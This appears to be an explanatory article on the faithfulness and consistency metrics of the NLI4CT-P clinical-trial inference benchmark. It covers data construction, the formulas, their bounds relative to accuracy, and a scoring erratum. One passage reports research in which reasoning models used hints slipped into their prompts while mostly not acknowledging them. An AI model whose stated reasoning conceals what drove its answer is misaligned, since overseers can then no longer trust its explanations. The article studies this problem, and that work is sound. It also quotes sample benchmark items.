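# Measuring the Faithfulness and Consistency of Language Model Predictions When the Input Is Changed

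## What is being measured, and how is the test built?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text supports or contradicts a statement. Researchers call the text the premise, and many call the statement the hypothesis. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual form of the task, which has three possible answers, or labels: entailment if the statement is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the premise does not show either. NLI has long served as a benchmark of language understanding, and it also has practical uses, such as checking claims against reports of medical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US register, lists more than 400,000 trials, so a system that could do this reliably would save clinicians a great deal of reading.

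A language model can pick the right label for a bad reason. One way to detect this is to change the statement and ask again. The model should change its answer if the correct label has changed and keep it otherwise. Consistency is the share of label-preserving pairs on which the model gives both versions the same label, right or wrong. Faithfulness is the share of label-altering pairs on which the model changes its label, counting only pairs whose original it judged correctly.

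The best-known test set that uses both scores is NLI4CT-P (Natural Language Inference for Clinical Trials, Perturbed). *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) introduced it for a shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same test data. Each example is labeled either entailment or contradiction.

### One statement, five rewrites

The premise in NLI4CT-P is one section of a clinical trial report, or the same section of two reports when the statement compares two trials. One statement is "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days." The "intervention" is the treatment under study, and the "primary trial" is the one the report describes. The report supports the statement, so the correct label is entailment. Jullien and colleagues use this statement to illustrate the five kinds of perturbed statement in the test.

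| Kind of change | Perturbed statement | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days" | Entailment |
| Contradiction rephrasing | "The primary clinical trial intervention protocol spans an entire year" | Contradiction |
| Appended text | A one-sentence definition of "lacks energy", then the original statement | Entailment |
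| Numerical paraphrase | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts 2 weeks" | Entailment |
| Numerical contradiction | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 3 hours" | Contradiction |

A model that understands the report should answer "entailment" to three of these and "contradiction" to the year and the three hours.

The two common ways to get a label out of a language model are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means writing the task out in words and leaving the model unchanged. Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, give the model the report section and the statement, then ask it to say in one word whether the statement is a contradiction or an entailment. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of the task, so that its internal parameters change. This need not involve training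 the whole model. Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, fine-tuned a model of 46.7 billion parameters by training just 6.8 million added ones, a technique known as low-rank adaptation. The scores are computed only from the labels, so prompted and fine-tuned models can be given the same test.

### Why one phrasing is not enough

Suppose a model sees only the original statement about 14 days and answers "entailment". It may have found the duration in the report and compared the two. Or it may have relied on the many words the statement shares with the report, or on a tendency for sentences written in this style to be true in its training data. An ordinary test marks the answer correct in all three cases. The version with three hours at least partly distinguishes them, because nearly every word still matches and a model that relies on shared words will still answer "entailment".

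Such shortcuts are well documented. Naik and colleagues examined the mistakes of a leading NLI model of the time and traced 29% of them to word overlap between premise and statement. Another 13% came from words like "no" and "not", which pushed the model towards "contradiction" whatever the sentence meant. A normal test set often fails to expose these shortcuts because it comes from the same process as the training set and has the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites an example from a widely used NLI data set, where the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples. A model that treats these words as a sign of contradiction will score well on both the training and test sets, even though the words themselves have nothing to do with entailment.

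The clinical data may have the same problem. In *NLI4CT*, the unperturbed predecessor of NLI4CT-P, Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the statements without the trial reports. It reached an F1 score of 0.626 on the test set, compared with 0.528 for the same model with the reports. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's "entailment" answers that were right, and recall, the share of true statements it labelled "entailment".) They nonetheless judge that the data contain few superficial cues, since a constant predictor, which gives every input the same label, would score 0.66. Accuracy seems the fairer measure here. Half of the statements are true, so a constant predictor would get 0.5 of them right, and BERT without the reports got 0.606. The statements alone therefore contain some cue to the label, but it is hard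 to say what it is. The researchers found a few unevenly distributed words, such as "not" and "more", but in the training set these words were evenly distributed or skewed the other way.

Perturbation tests are older than the clinical data. In 2018 Naik and colleagues built theirs with simple rules. They replaced words with antonyms and altered numbers to test models' reasoning, and they added phrases such as "and true is true" to statements to test whether irrelevant words would affect predictions. That phrase cannot change the correct label, yet it cut the strongest model's accuracy from 74% to 47%. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, for which experts make small edits to existing test items that typically do change the label. Their "contrast consistency" is stricter than the consistency defined above, because a model passes only if it is right on every item in the set.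 *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows from software testing. It includes invariance tests, in which a change should not affect the prediction, and directional expectation tests, in which the prediction should change in a known way. In one commercial system for detecting the sentiment of tweets, replacing one place name with another changed the prediction in about a fifth of cases. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that tests like these check the relation between two outputs, not whether either output is correct. Consistency in NLI4CT-P is essentially an invariance test, and faithfulness is a directional one with the extra condition that the model got the original right.

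### From trial reports to perturbed statements

The test is built from the 2023 data set, for which Jullien and colleagues took 1,000 breast cancer trial reports with published results from ClinicalTrials.gov. They divided each report into four sections: who may take part (eligibility criteria), what treatment they receive (intervention), what the trial measured (results), and what harmful signs and symptoms appeared (adverse events). Four domain experts, including organisers of clinical trials, wrote statements about single sections, and one of the four did most of the work. An expert first wrote a true statement, preferably one that required reading several lines of the section, then rewrote it as a false one, trying to keep the style and length the same so that neither would reveal the label. This produced 2,400 labelled statements, half true and half false, with 1,700 for training, 200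 for development (the set on which teams tune their systems) and 500 for testing.

To check the labels, three volunteers relabelled 100 test items and agreed with the official labels 85% of the time on average. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.83. This presumably measures how well the volunteers agreed with one another, since 85% agreement on two evenly split labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. Either way, the task is not trivial for people, and some of the original labels may be debatable even before the inputs are changed.

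The 2023 paper listed the absence of perturbed items as a limitation, and NLI4CT-P added them a year later. Jullien and colleagues perturbed only the statements in the development and test sets, leaving the premises and the training set unchanged. For paraphrases, contradictions and changed numbers, they prompted ChatGPT 3.5 to write three new versions of each statement, and people then corrected the output. For appended text, they attached definitions from the NCI Thesaurus, a vocabulary of cancer terms, without rewriting the statements. These definitions were 15 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and nearly doubled the length of an average statement.

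The organisers kept the kinds of change secret until the test phase closed on 31 January 2024. Their SemEval website listed numbers, vocabulary, syntax and meaning as targets but didn't explain how they would be changed. The organisers wanted generally robust systems, and a team that knew the method could have trained for it. Several teams still guessed well enough to produce similar training data.

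The prompt for numerical paraphrases allows ChatGPT to change only numbers and units, so six weeks becomes 42 days and 2 patients out of 73 becomes 2.74%. For numerical contradictions, six weeks becomes 50 days. The prompt for ordinary paraphrases allows rewrites that say less than the original. In one of its example answers, a statement that the trial sets no age range becomes a statement that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. The new sentence follows from the original, so it is true whenever the original is, but it can also be true when the original is false. For example, a trial with an age limit of 65 does set an age range, but it can still admit someone aged 40. The human reviewers would have had to notice such cases one at a time.

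### Which changes alter the label?

Each of the 500 test statements has three paraphrases, three contradictory rephrasings and three versions with appended text, which gives 1,500 of each type. Only statements containing a number or unit could be changed numerically, and reviewers discarded poor rewrites, which left 224 numerical paraphrases and 276 numerical contradictions. The test set therefore has 5,000 perturbed statements, or 5,500 items with the originals. The same process produced another 1,942 perturbed statements for the development set.

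Of the 5,000 items, 864 are label-altering, meaning that their correct label differs from the original's, and the other 4,136 are label-preserving. Paraphrases and appended definitions are meant to keep the label, so any change has to come from the two kinds of contradiction. Half of the 500 original statements are true, and contradicting each of these 250 three times gives 750 items whose label changes from entailment to contradiction. Liu and Thoma report that 114 of the numerical contradictions also started from true statements.

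The overall label counts offer a check. Gema and colleagues count 1,841 entailments and 3,659 contradictions among the 5,500 test items. Without the originals, 250 of each, that leaves 1,591 entailments among the perturbed statements. Paraphrases and definitions of true statements account for 1,500 of them, so the other 91 must be numerical paraphrases of true statements. Everything then adds up:

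| Kind of change | Original true | Original false | Total | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Appended text | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Contradiction rephrasing | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Numerical paraphrase | 91 | 133 | 224 | 0 |
| Numerical contradiction | 114 | 162 | 276 | 114 |
| All perturbed statements | 2,455 | 2,545 | 5,000 | 864 |

The competition papers may give the two totals the wrong way round. For example, *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 4,136 under "altering" and 864 under "preserving", which cannot be right given the label counts.

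All 864 label changes are from entailment to contradiction, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can detect that a false statement has become true.

The table also shows that "label-preserving" is a wider category than "meaning-preserving". Suppose the original statement had wrongly put the protocol at 30 days. Changing 30 days to three hours would change the meaning, but the statement would still be false, so the correct label would be "contradiction" both times. NLI4CT-P has 912 such items, made up of 750 contradiction rephrasings and 162 numerical contradictions of statements that were already false. They are 22% of the 4,136 pairs behind the consistency score. Jullien and colleagues describe consistency as a matter of semantically equivalent inputs, as does the *Erratum* in which the organisers later corrected their published consistency scores, but that description does not fit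 these pairs. On them, a consistent model keeps rejecting the statement when one falsehood replaces another. This is reasonable to test, but it has little to do with recognising a paraphrase.

Some of the 750 reworded items among these may also have the wrong label. According to the task paper, a contradiction rephrasing contradicts the original and is "therefore" always labelled as a contradiction. That inference works only if the original is true, because a sentence that contradicts a false statement may well be true. One of the example answers in the ChatGPT prompt turns a statement that certain women are eligible for a trial into a statement that the trial excludes them. If the trial does exclude them, the rewrite is true and the label "contradiction" is wrong. Human reviewers may have reworded such cases, but they cannot have removed any, because all 1,500 contradiction rephrasings are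 still in the test set. The counts do not show how many wrong labels remain. Some of the labels for altered numbers and appended definitions are doubtful for other reasons.

### Three meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has at least two other established meanings in research on language models, and both turn up in medical work.

The older of them concerns explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. The question has become pressing now that models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought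 Is Not Explainability*, ask that a faithful chain of thought identify all the causally important factors behind an answer and describe correctly how they relate. They argue that many fall short. In one experiment they cite, researchers slipped a ready-made answer into the prompt, and the models often adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model from early 2025, about 39%. (Tests of this type can overstate the problem, as they also note.)

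The SemEval website blurs this line when it describes faithful reasoning as making "correct predictions for the correct reasons". The NLI4CT-P score measures only whether a label flips when it should, which is at best indirect evidence about reasons. A model could correctly reject the three-hour protocol but justify the answer with an invented remark about dosage. It would get full credit on NLI4CT-P even though its explanation is unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If a model instead accepted the three hours and truthfully reported that it had only matched words, its explanation would be faithful, but its NLI4CT-P score would be lower. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The NLI4CT-P score requires those labels, since it counts only pairs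 whose original the model judged correctly.

The remaining meaning of faithfulness applies to a piece of text, and concerns whether a summary sticks to its source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a strict version, in which a summary sentence is faithful only if the source document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, applies the idea to summaries of clinical trial records. This study is particularly easy to confuse with NLI4CT-P because the two share a subject and much of their method, but Williams uses NLI to measure faithfulness, while NLI4CT-P tests how well models perform NLI. Williams had three language models write 1,800 summaries for doctors, patients and insurers. A separate NLI model took the trial record as its premise and each summary sentence as its hypothesis. A summary's faithfulness score was the share of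 its sentences to which that model gave an entailment probability above 0.5. The score can be no more reliable than the NLI model, and if that model relies on shared words, a summary that copies the record's vocabulary but gets a number wrong may still pass as faithful.

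## How are the two scores calculated, and how do they differ from accuracy?

Both scores compare the label a model gives to an original statement with the label it gives to a perturbed version. Jullien and colleagues write yᵢ for the original statement, xᵢ for the perturbed one and f for the model's prediction. The formulas need numbers for labels, so let entailment be 1 and contradiction 0. The difference |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| is then 1 if the model changed its answer and 0 if it kept it. Faithfulness is the average of this difference:

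Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

The sum runs over the pairs that meet two conditions: the correct labels of xᵢ and yᵢ differ, and the model labelled yᵢ correctly. N is the number of such pairs. Consistency is the average of the opposite event, an unchanged answer:

Consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|)

This sum includes every pair whose correct labels match, with no second condition. A model therefore gets the same credit for getting both members of a pair wrong as for getting both right.

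Faithfulness requires the model's original answer to be correct so that it gets no credit for changing from one wrong answer to another. For example, a model might reject the true statement that a treatment lasts 14 days, then accept the false one that it lasts three hours. Without the condition, it would get full credit for this change. Since there are only two labels, every change that meets the condition is to the right one. Faithfulness is therefore the model's accuracy on the altered statements whose originals it got right.

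The drawback is that N depends on the model. In NLI4CT-P, consistency is always calculated on all 4,136 label-preserving pairs, while faithfulness is calculated on at most 864, and each true original that a model wrongly rejects removes at least three of those. A model that accepts 200 of the 250 true originals leaves roughly 690 pairs, and one that accepts 100 leaves about half as many. Two models' faithfulness scores can therefore be based on different statements, and the weaker model's statements may well be easier.

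*TrustDABench* (2026), a test of language models on data analysis, applies a similar condition to changes that preserve meaning. Its main robustness score counts failures only on questions the model solved in their original form, which separates robustness from basic ability. A companion score divides the same failures by the total number of original questions, so the denominator is the same for every model.

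Accuracy compares each prediction with the correct label. Jullien and colleagues measure basic performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for entailment and contradiction, calculated only on the 500 original statements. A system's three main scores in the shared task (macro F1, faithfulness and consistency) therefore come from three different sets of items.

### A worked example

Suppose the trial reports support ten statements, each with one altered version and one paraphrase. A model accepts eight of the originals and wrongly rejects the other two.

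On the altered versions, the model changes its answer for six of the eight statements it had accepted and answers "contradiction" for the two it had rejected. Its faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Its accuracy on the altered versions is 8/10, because the two rejections are now correct.

On the paraphrases, the model still accepts seven of the eight statements it accepted before and still rejects the other two. Its consistency is 9/10, since nine answers stayed the same, but its accuracy is 7/10.

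| | Both right | Only original right | Only new version right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paraphrases | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Much of the difference between the scores comes from the two statements that the model misjudged from the start. They raise its accuracy on the altered versions, lower its accuracy on the paraphrases, raise its consistency, and don't affect its faithfulness. A model can become less consistent by correcting its mistakes. If this model had accepted the paraphrases of those two statements, its accuracy on paraphrases would have risen from 7/10 to 9/10, and its consistency would have fallen from 9/10 to 7/10.

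Confusing the two scores can therefore be harmful. The shared task's *Erratum* explains that the organisers first published accuracy figures as consistency scores.

### What accuracy forces and what it leaves open

Consistency and accuracy are different, but they are not independent. Call the accuracy on the originals a, the accuracy on the paraphrases b, and the share of pairs on which the model is right both times p. The model is then right on only the original in a − p of the pairs, right on only the paraphrase in b − p, and wrong on both in the remaining 1 − a − b + p. With two labels, a model that is wrong on both versions must have given the same wrong label twice. The consistent pairs are therefore those with two right answers and those with two wrong ones:

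Consistency = p + (1 − a − b + p) = 1 − a − b + 2p

Once the accuracies are fixed, only p can vary. It cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, so consistency can be at most 1 − |a − b|. It also cannot fall below zero or below a + b − 1, because the two sets of right answers must overlap when a + b is greater than 1. Consistency must therefore be at least |a + b − 1|. In the worked example, a was 0.8 and b was 0.7, so consistency had to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The model's consistency was 0.9, the highest its accuracies allowed.

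*Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same limits for a different problem, which was to find out whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. In a perturbation test, the comparison is between one model's answers to two phrasings.

The table gives the limits for a model that is equally accurate on both versions. It also gives the consistency expected if errors on the two versions were unrelated, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

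| Accuracy on both versions | Lowest possible consistency | Consistency with unrelated errors | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

High accuracy thus guarantees high consistency. A model that is right 95% of the time on both versions will score at least 0.90, regardless of which items it gets wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses the 0.905 figure to argue that raw agreement mostly restates accuracy. A large gap between the two accuracies limits consistency. A model that is right on 90% of the originals and 60% of the paraphrases cannot score above 0.7.

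When two sets of predictions have the same mid-range accuracy, they can still differ on many questions, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to a question with their most common answers across several paraphrases. In one case, the two differed on 23% of questions even though accuracy was identical.

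One way to take accuracy into account is to use Cohen's kappa, as Geirhos and colleagues do. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. In the worked example, chance agreement on the paraphrases is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. A kappa of zero would mean that success on the original does not help predict success on the paraphrase, which would be a poor result because the two sentences mean the same thing.

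Kappa still depends partly on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa must be low when the two accuracies differ substantially, and that it is undefined when both are perfect, because there are no errors to compare. When both accuracies are nearly perfect, the denominator is tiny, and Geirhos and colleagues found in simulations that kappa becomes unstable.

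Similar limits apply to faithfulness, which is p/a on the label-altering pairs. In the worked example, accuracy was 0.8 on both the originals and the altered versions, so p had to be between 0.6 and 0.8 and faithfulness between 0.75 and 1. The model got the lowest possible score, 0.75, because it was never wrong on both versions of a statement, so every mistake on an altered version counted against it. Models that overlook alterations produce this pattern because they give the same label to a statement and its opposite, and exactly one of those two answers is right.

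With a third label, such as neutral, two wrong answers no longer have to match. A model that is always wrong is perfectly consistent when there are two labels, but its consistency could be anything from 0 to 1 when there are three. In general, the upper limit on consistency stays the same, but the lower limit becomes a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The lower limit differs from the two-label case only when the two accuracies add up to less than 1.

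Faithfulness also needs a new definition when there are three labels, because a change of label is not always a correction. A model might move from entailment to neutral when the right answer is contradiction. The formula fails too, because with labels numbered 0, 1 and 2, a move from 0 to 2 would count twice as much as a move from 0 to 1.

When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers also have to decide whether two different wrong answers count as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues count them as agreement because their measure is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Faghih and colleagues tried both options on mathematics problems. The stronger models looked fairly stable when answers were scored only as right or wrong, but still varied somewhat when each wrong number counted as a separate answer.

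### Paraphrastic consistency

Every comparison in NLI4CT-P includes the original statement, though the expert who wrote it could have worded it in many other ways. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, treat all phrasings alike. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency (P_C), is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two phrasings of the same problem.

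To estimate it, they collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems from two variants of NLI. In one variant, the model decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, learning that the bowling ball fell in the gutter weakens the conclusion that a woman is getting a strike. In the other variant, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

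The derivation is short. Put all the phrasings of one problem in a bucket, and let θ be the share of them that the model gets right. Two phrasings drawn at random from the bucket are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². The model is right on just one of them with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Averaging over all the buckets gives:

P_C = 1 − 2 × (average of θ(1 − θ))

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of an outcome that is right with probability θ and wrong otherwise. Its average over the buckets is the variance due to paraphrasing, so P_C is 1 minus twice that variance. The total variance is A(1 − A), where A is the model's overall accuracy, and the rest of it arises because some problems are harder than others.

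At 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose a model gets four out of five phrasings right for every problem. All of the variance is then due to paraphrasing, so P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.68. Now suppose another model gets every phrasing right for 80% of the problems and every phrasing wrong for the other 20%. None of the variance is due to paraphrasing, so P_C is 1. Both models would be expected to score 80% on an ordinary test with one phrasing per problem, even though the first can apparently solve every problem and the second fails on a fifth of them. At the same accuracy, if half of the variance were due to paraphrasing, P_C would be 0.84.

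The minimum of 0.68 is higher than the 0.60 in the table of limits and equals the table's figure for unrelated errors. A model's answers to the original wording and to one particular paraphrase can agree less often than chance if the model does systematically well on one and badly on the other. This cannot happen with two random draws from the same bucket.

The formula can also draw the same phrasing twice, which raises the model's score slightly. If four out of five phrasings are right, only six of the ten possible pairs of different phrasings agree, a rate of 0.60. The difference shrinks as buckets grow, and buckets in this data set contain seven or eight paraphrases on average.

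Srikanth and colleagues want to separate failures of language from failures of reasoning. They look at correctness instead of the model's confidence because either kind of failure could cause low confidence. How well they can separate the two depends on the paraphrases. The paraphrasing rules allow small added details as long as the situation and the correct label stay the same, so a man who "got a discount" may become one who saved 10% with a coupon. A model that fails only on the second version may have trouble with the wording, or it may lack a fact about coupons.

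A high P_C doesn't mean a model is good at the task either. On the task of choosing between explanations, a simple model based on short word sequences reached a P_C of 100% with an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing.

### Requiring every version to be right

A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every version right. For pairs with opposite labels, the pass rate equals the accuracy on the originals multiplied by the faithfulness, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 in the worked example.

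Gardner and colleagues applied the rule to film reviews that experts had edited to reverse the sentiment. BERT classified 93.8% of original reviews and 84.2% of edited ones correctly, but it got both versions right in only 77.8% of pairs. This is about the lowest possible share given those two accuracies, so in nearly all the failed pairs BERT gave both versions the same label.

Pass rates tend to rise with accuracy, which makes them hard to compare. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore compare a model's pass rate with those possible for an equally accurate model. Suppose a test has n pairs and a model gets k of the 2n items right. The number of complete pairs, those with both items right, is at least k − n and at most k/2. Johnson and Marasović count all the ways to distribute k right answers over the items. Relative consistency is the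 share of these that produce no more complete pairs than the model achieved.

With 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 complete pairs has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 150 right answers and 55 complete pairs has a relative consistency of 37%. The second model is more useful, but its right answers come in pairs slightly less often than expected by chance.

The same method distinguishes two of Gardner and colleagues' models that had nearly identical pass rates. A grammar parser passed 17.3% of its sets and a reading comprehension model passed 17.6%, but their relative consistencies were about 0% and 98%. The parser was more accurate, so it should have had a much higher pass rate. The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. In practice, hard originals often have hard variants, which would raise any model's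 relative consistency.

Passing also gets harder as the number of versions grows. A model that has a 90% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, would pass 81% of sets of two, 59% of sets of five and 35% of sets of ten. Real errors are not independent, but the pass rate still falls as versions are added. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models produced more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases went from one to five. Pass rates are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of versions.

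Wrong labels also distort the score more under this rule. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would fail about 18% of sets of ten. NLI4CT-P has at least nine perturbed versions of each statement and some doubtful labels, so an all-versions score on it would be hard to interpret.

*MultiQ&A* (2025) treats the all-versions score as a worst case and compares it with a best case, which counts a question as correct if the model answers at least one version correctly. Faghih and colleagues use the same two scores and interpret the gap between them as knowledge that a model has but cannot reliably retrieve. In some cases, models got the original wording wrong but at least one paraphrase right for 30% of all questions. Part of this is probably luck, since each extra phrasing gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

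All-versions scoring also works when the data change and the wording stays the same. *DCP-Bench-Open* (2025) tests whether language models can translate combinatorial problems into programs that a computer can solve. The comparison covers only 23 problems. The best models' programs worked on the example data in the prompt for 18 of them (78.3%), but on all the hidden data sets for only 14 (60.9%).

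In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend the strict rule for language models that judge which of two answers is better. They count a judge as robust only if it picks the better answer both before and after a change, such as swapping the order of the answers. They consider a judge that is consistently wrong no more fit for use than an inconsistent one.

That is a good argument when someone is deciding whether to use a system. It is less helpful for finding out what is wrong with one, because stable and unstable errors probably have different causes. Publishing the number of pairs in each of the four cases in the worked example would serve both purposes, since all the scores for pairs can be calculated from those counts.

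### Stable but wrong

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, who introduced NLI4CT-P, later reported an extreme case of stable errors in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025). They wrote templates for four kinds of clinical reasoning and generated ten NLI items from each. The items test whether a model can tell a causal claim from a mere observation, judge whether a drug and dose suit a patient, weigh a clinician's diagnosis against the evidence, and consider severity as well as frequency when assessing risk. The items use three labels, including neutral. Six models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, answered every item ten times, both with and without a written chain of thought.

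Jullien and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.25, although their results for individual models and tasks average closer to 0.21. Both figures are lower than the one third expected from random guessing. Yet the answers to each item hardly varied. On average, 87% matched the most common answer, compared with about 49% for ten random guesses among three labels.

The gap was widest for drugs and doses, where accuracy was 0.04 and consistency was 0.87. In one example, the premise describes a patient with severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The statement predicts better blood sugar control, lower cardiovascular risk and long-term kidney protection. The intended label is contradiction, because metformin can cause a potentially fatal build-up of acid in such patients. One answer was "neutral", on the grounds that metformin is not known to protect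 the kidneys.

The models seem to make these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. When asked directly whether statements such as "this dosage is contraindicated" were true, they had an average accuracy of 0.918. The researchers conclude that the models have this knowledge but apply crude rules of thumb when they judge an inference. The stability of the wrong answers fits that conclusion, because with three labels the models could have varied between two wrong answers, but they mostly repeated the same one. Stability would have meant little with two labels, since a model with an accuracy of 0.04 would have had only one wrong answer to give.

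However, this measure compares repeated answers to exactly the same input, while consistency in NLI4CT-P compares answers to an original and a perturbed statement. It therefore measures the randomness of a model's output, not its sensitivity to wording. A model could give one answer ten times to one phrasing and a different answer ten times to another. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling so that any change in the answer had to come from the change in wording.

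Consistent disagreement with an answer key can also mean that the key is wrong. One of the causal items describes a trial without a comparison group, in which 40% of wounds had healed by day 14, and the statement claims that the treatment speeds up healing. Under the template for such items, the correct label is "contradiction". But the trial provides insufficient evidence for the claim, not evidence that it is false, and Jullien and colleagues describe a "neutral" answer to this item as correct. A model that answered "neutral" ten times would have an accuracy of 0 if the label were "contradiction" and 1 if it were "neutral", but its consistency would be 1 either way.

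## Can a model that ignores the premise still score well?

The simplest way to ignore a premise is to give every input the same label. In NLI4CT-P, a model could do this by always answering "entailment" or always answering "contradiction", and either way its consistency would be perfect because its answer never changes. Faithfulness differs between the two because every label-altering pair goes from entailment to contradiction. A model that always answers "entailment" gets all 250 originals labeled entailment right but misses all 864 changes, so its faithfulness is zero. A model that always answers "contradiction" gets none of those originals right, which leaves no pairs to average over, so its faithfulness is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

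| | Always "entailment" | Always "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Macro F1 on the originals | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 0 | Undefined |

The first predictor is easy to spot from its two scores. The second is harder to catch, because a tiny change gives it an excellent faithfulness score. Suppose a model accepts a single true original and answers "contradiction" to the other 5,499 items. It changes its answer on every altered version of that statement, so its faithfulness is 1. It also wrongly rejects the statement's paraphrases, but these are at most nine of the 4,136 label-preserving pairs, so its consistency is about 0.998. The problem shows up only in a measure of basic performance, the model's macro F1, which is 0.34.

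### The erratum

The organisers' first consistency scores were not affected in this way, because they actually measured accuracy. According to the *Erratum*, the code compared each prediction on a label-preserving item with the correct label, when it should have compared it with the model's prediction on the original. Of the 4,136 items, 1,591 are labelled entailment and 2,545 contradiction, so a model that always predicts entailment would get 0.385 and one that always predicts contradiction would get 0.615, although both should score 1.

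One real entry was very close to the first of these. Concordia University's system had a published consistency of 0.392, the lowest of the 25 systems in the task paper, but the corrected figure is 0.958, the highest. Its published faithfulness was 0.03, so it presumably answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

All 25 systems scored higher on consistency than on accuracy on the new versions, by a median of 0.073. Consistency gives a model credit for two matching wrong answers, while accuracy on the new versions gives it credit for correcting a mistake. Consistency minus accuracy is the share of pairs with two wrong answers minus the share on which the model corrected itself. Every system in the table gave two wrong answers more often than it corrected itself.

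The six systems with the lowest published faithfulness received the six largest corrections, as one would expect if they leaned towards "entailment". Such a system labels both a false statement and its paraphrases "entailment", which is consistent but wrong. Since 62% of the label-preserving items are false, the mistaken scoring penalised these answers heavily, while the corrected scoring does not penalise them.

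The error is visible in one of the competition papers. Liu and Thoma report that their system labelled 162 of the 224 numerical paraphrases correctly, an accuracy of 0.7232. Their table of consistency scores by type of change gives the same figure for these items. Of the 62 paraphrases that the system got wrong, 34 had originals that it had judged correctly. It got both versions wrong in the other 28 pairs, which the formula counts as consistent.

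The correction seems to affect the paper's overall conclusions, although the organisers write that these remain unchanged. Jullien and colleagues had reported that average faithfulness, at 0.72, was clearly higher than average consistency, at 0.67. The corrected consistency scores average 0.78, which reverses the order. The paper had also reported that only one of the 25 systems reached a consistency of 0.8, and after the correction ten do.

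### The published F1 is probably not macro F1

The organisers describe their measure of basic performance as macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that always gives the same label has an F1 of 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is 0.333. The previous year's competition used the same 500 original statements, but its report, *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), gives such a model's score as 0.667, which is the F1 for the entailment label alone.

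Their results fit this reading. One rule-based system had a precision of 0.500, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.667, exactly the scores a system would get by always answering "entailment" if only that label counted. Averaged over both labels, its recall would have been 0.5. Jullien and colleagues also note that several systems with very high recall almost always answered "entailment".

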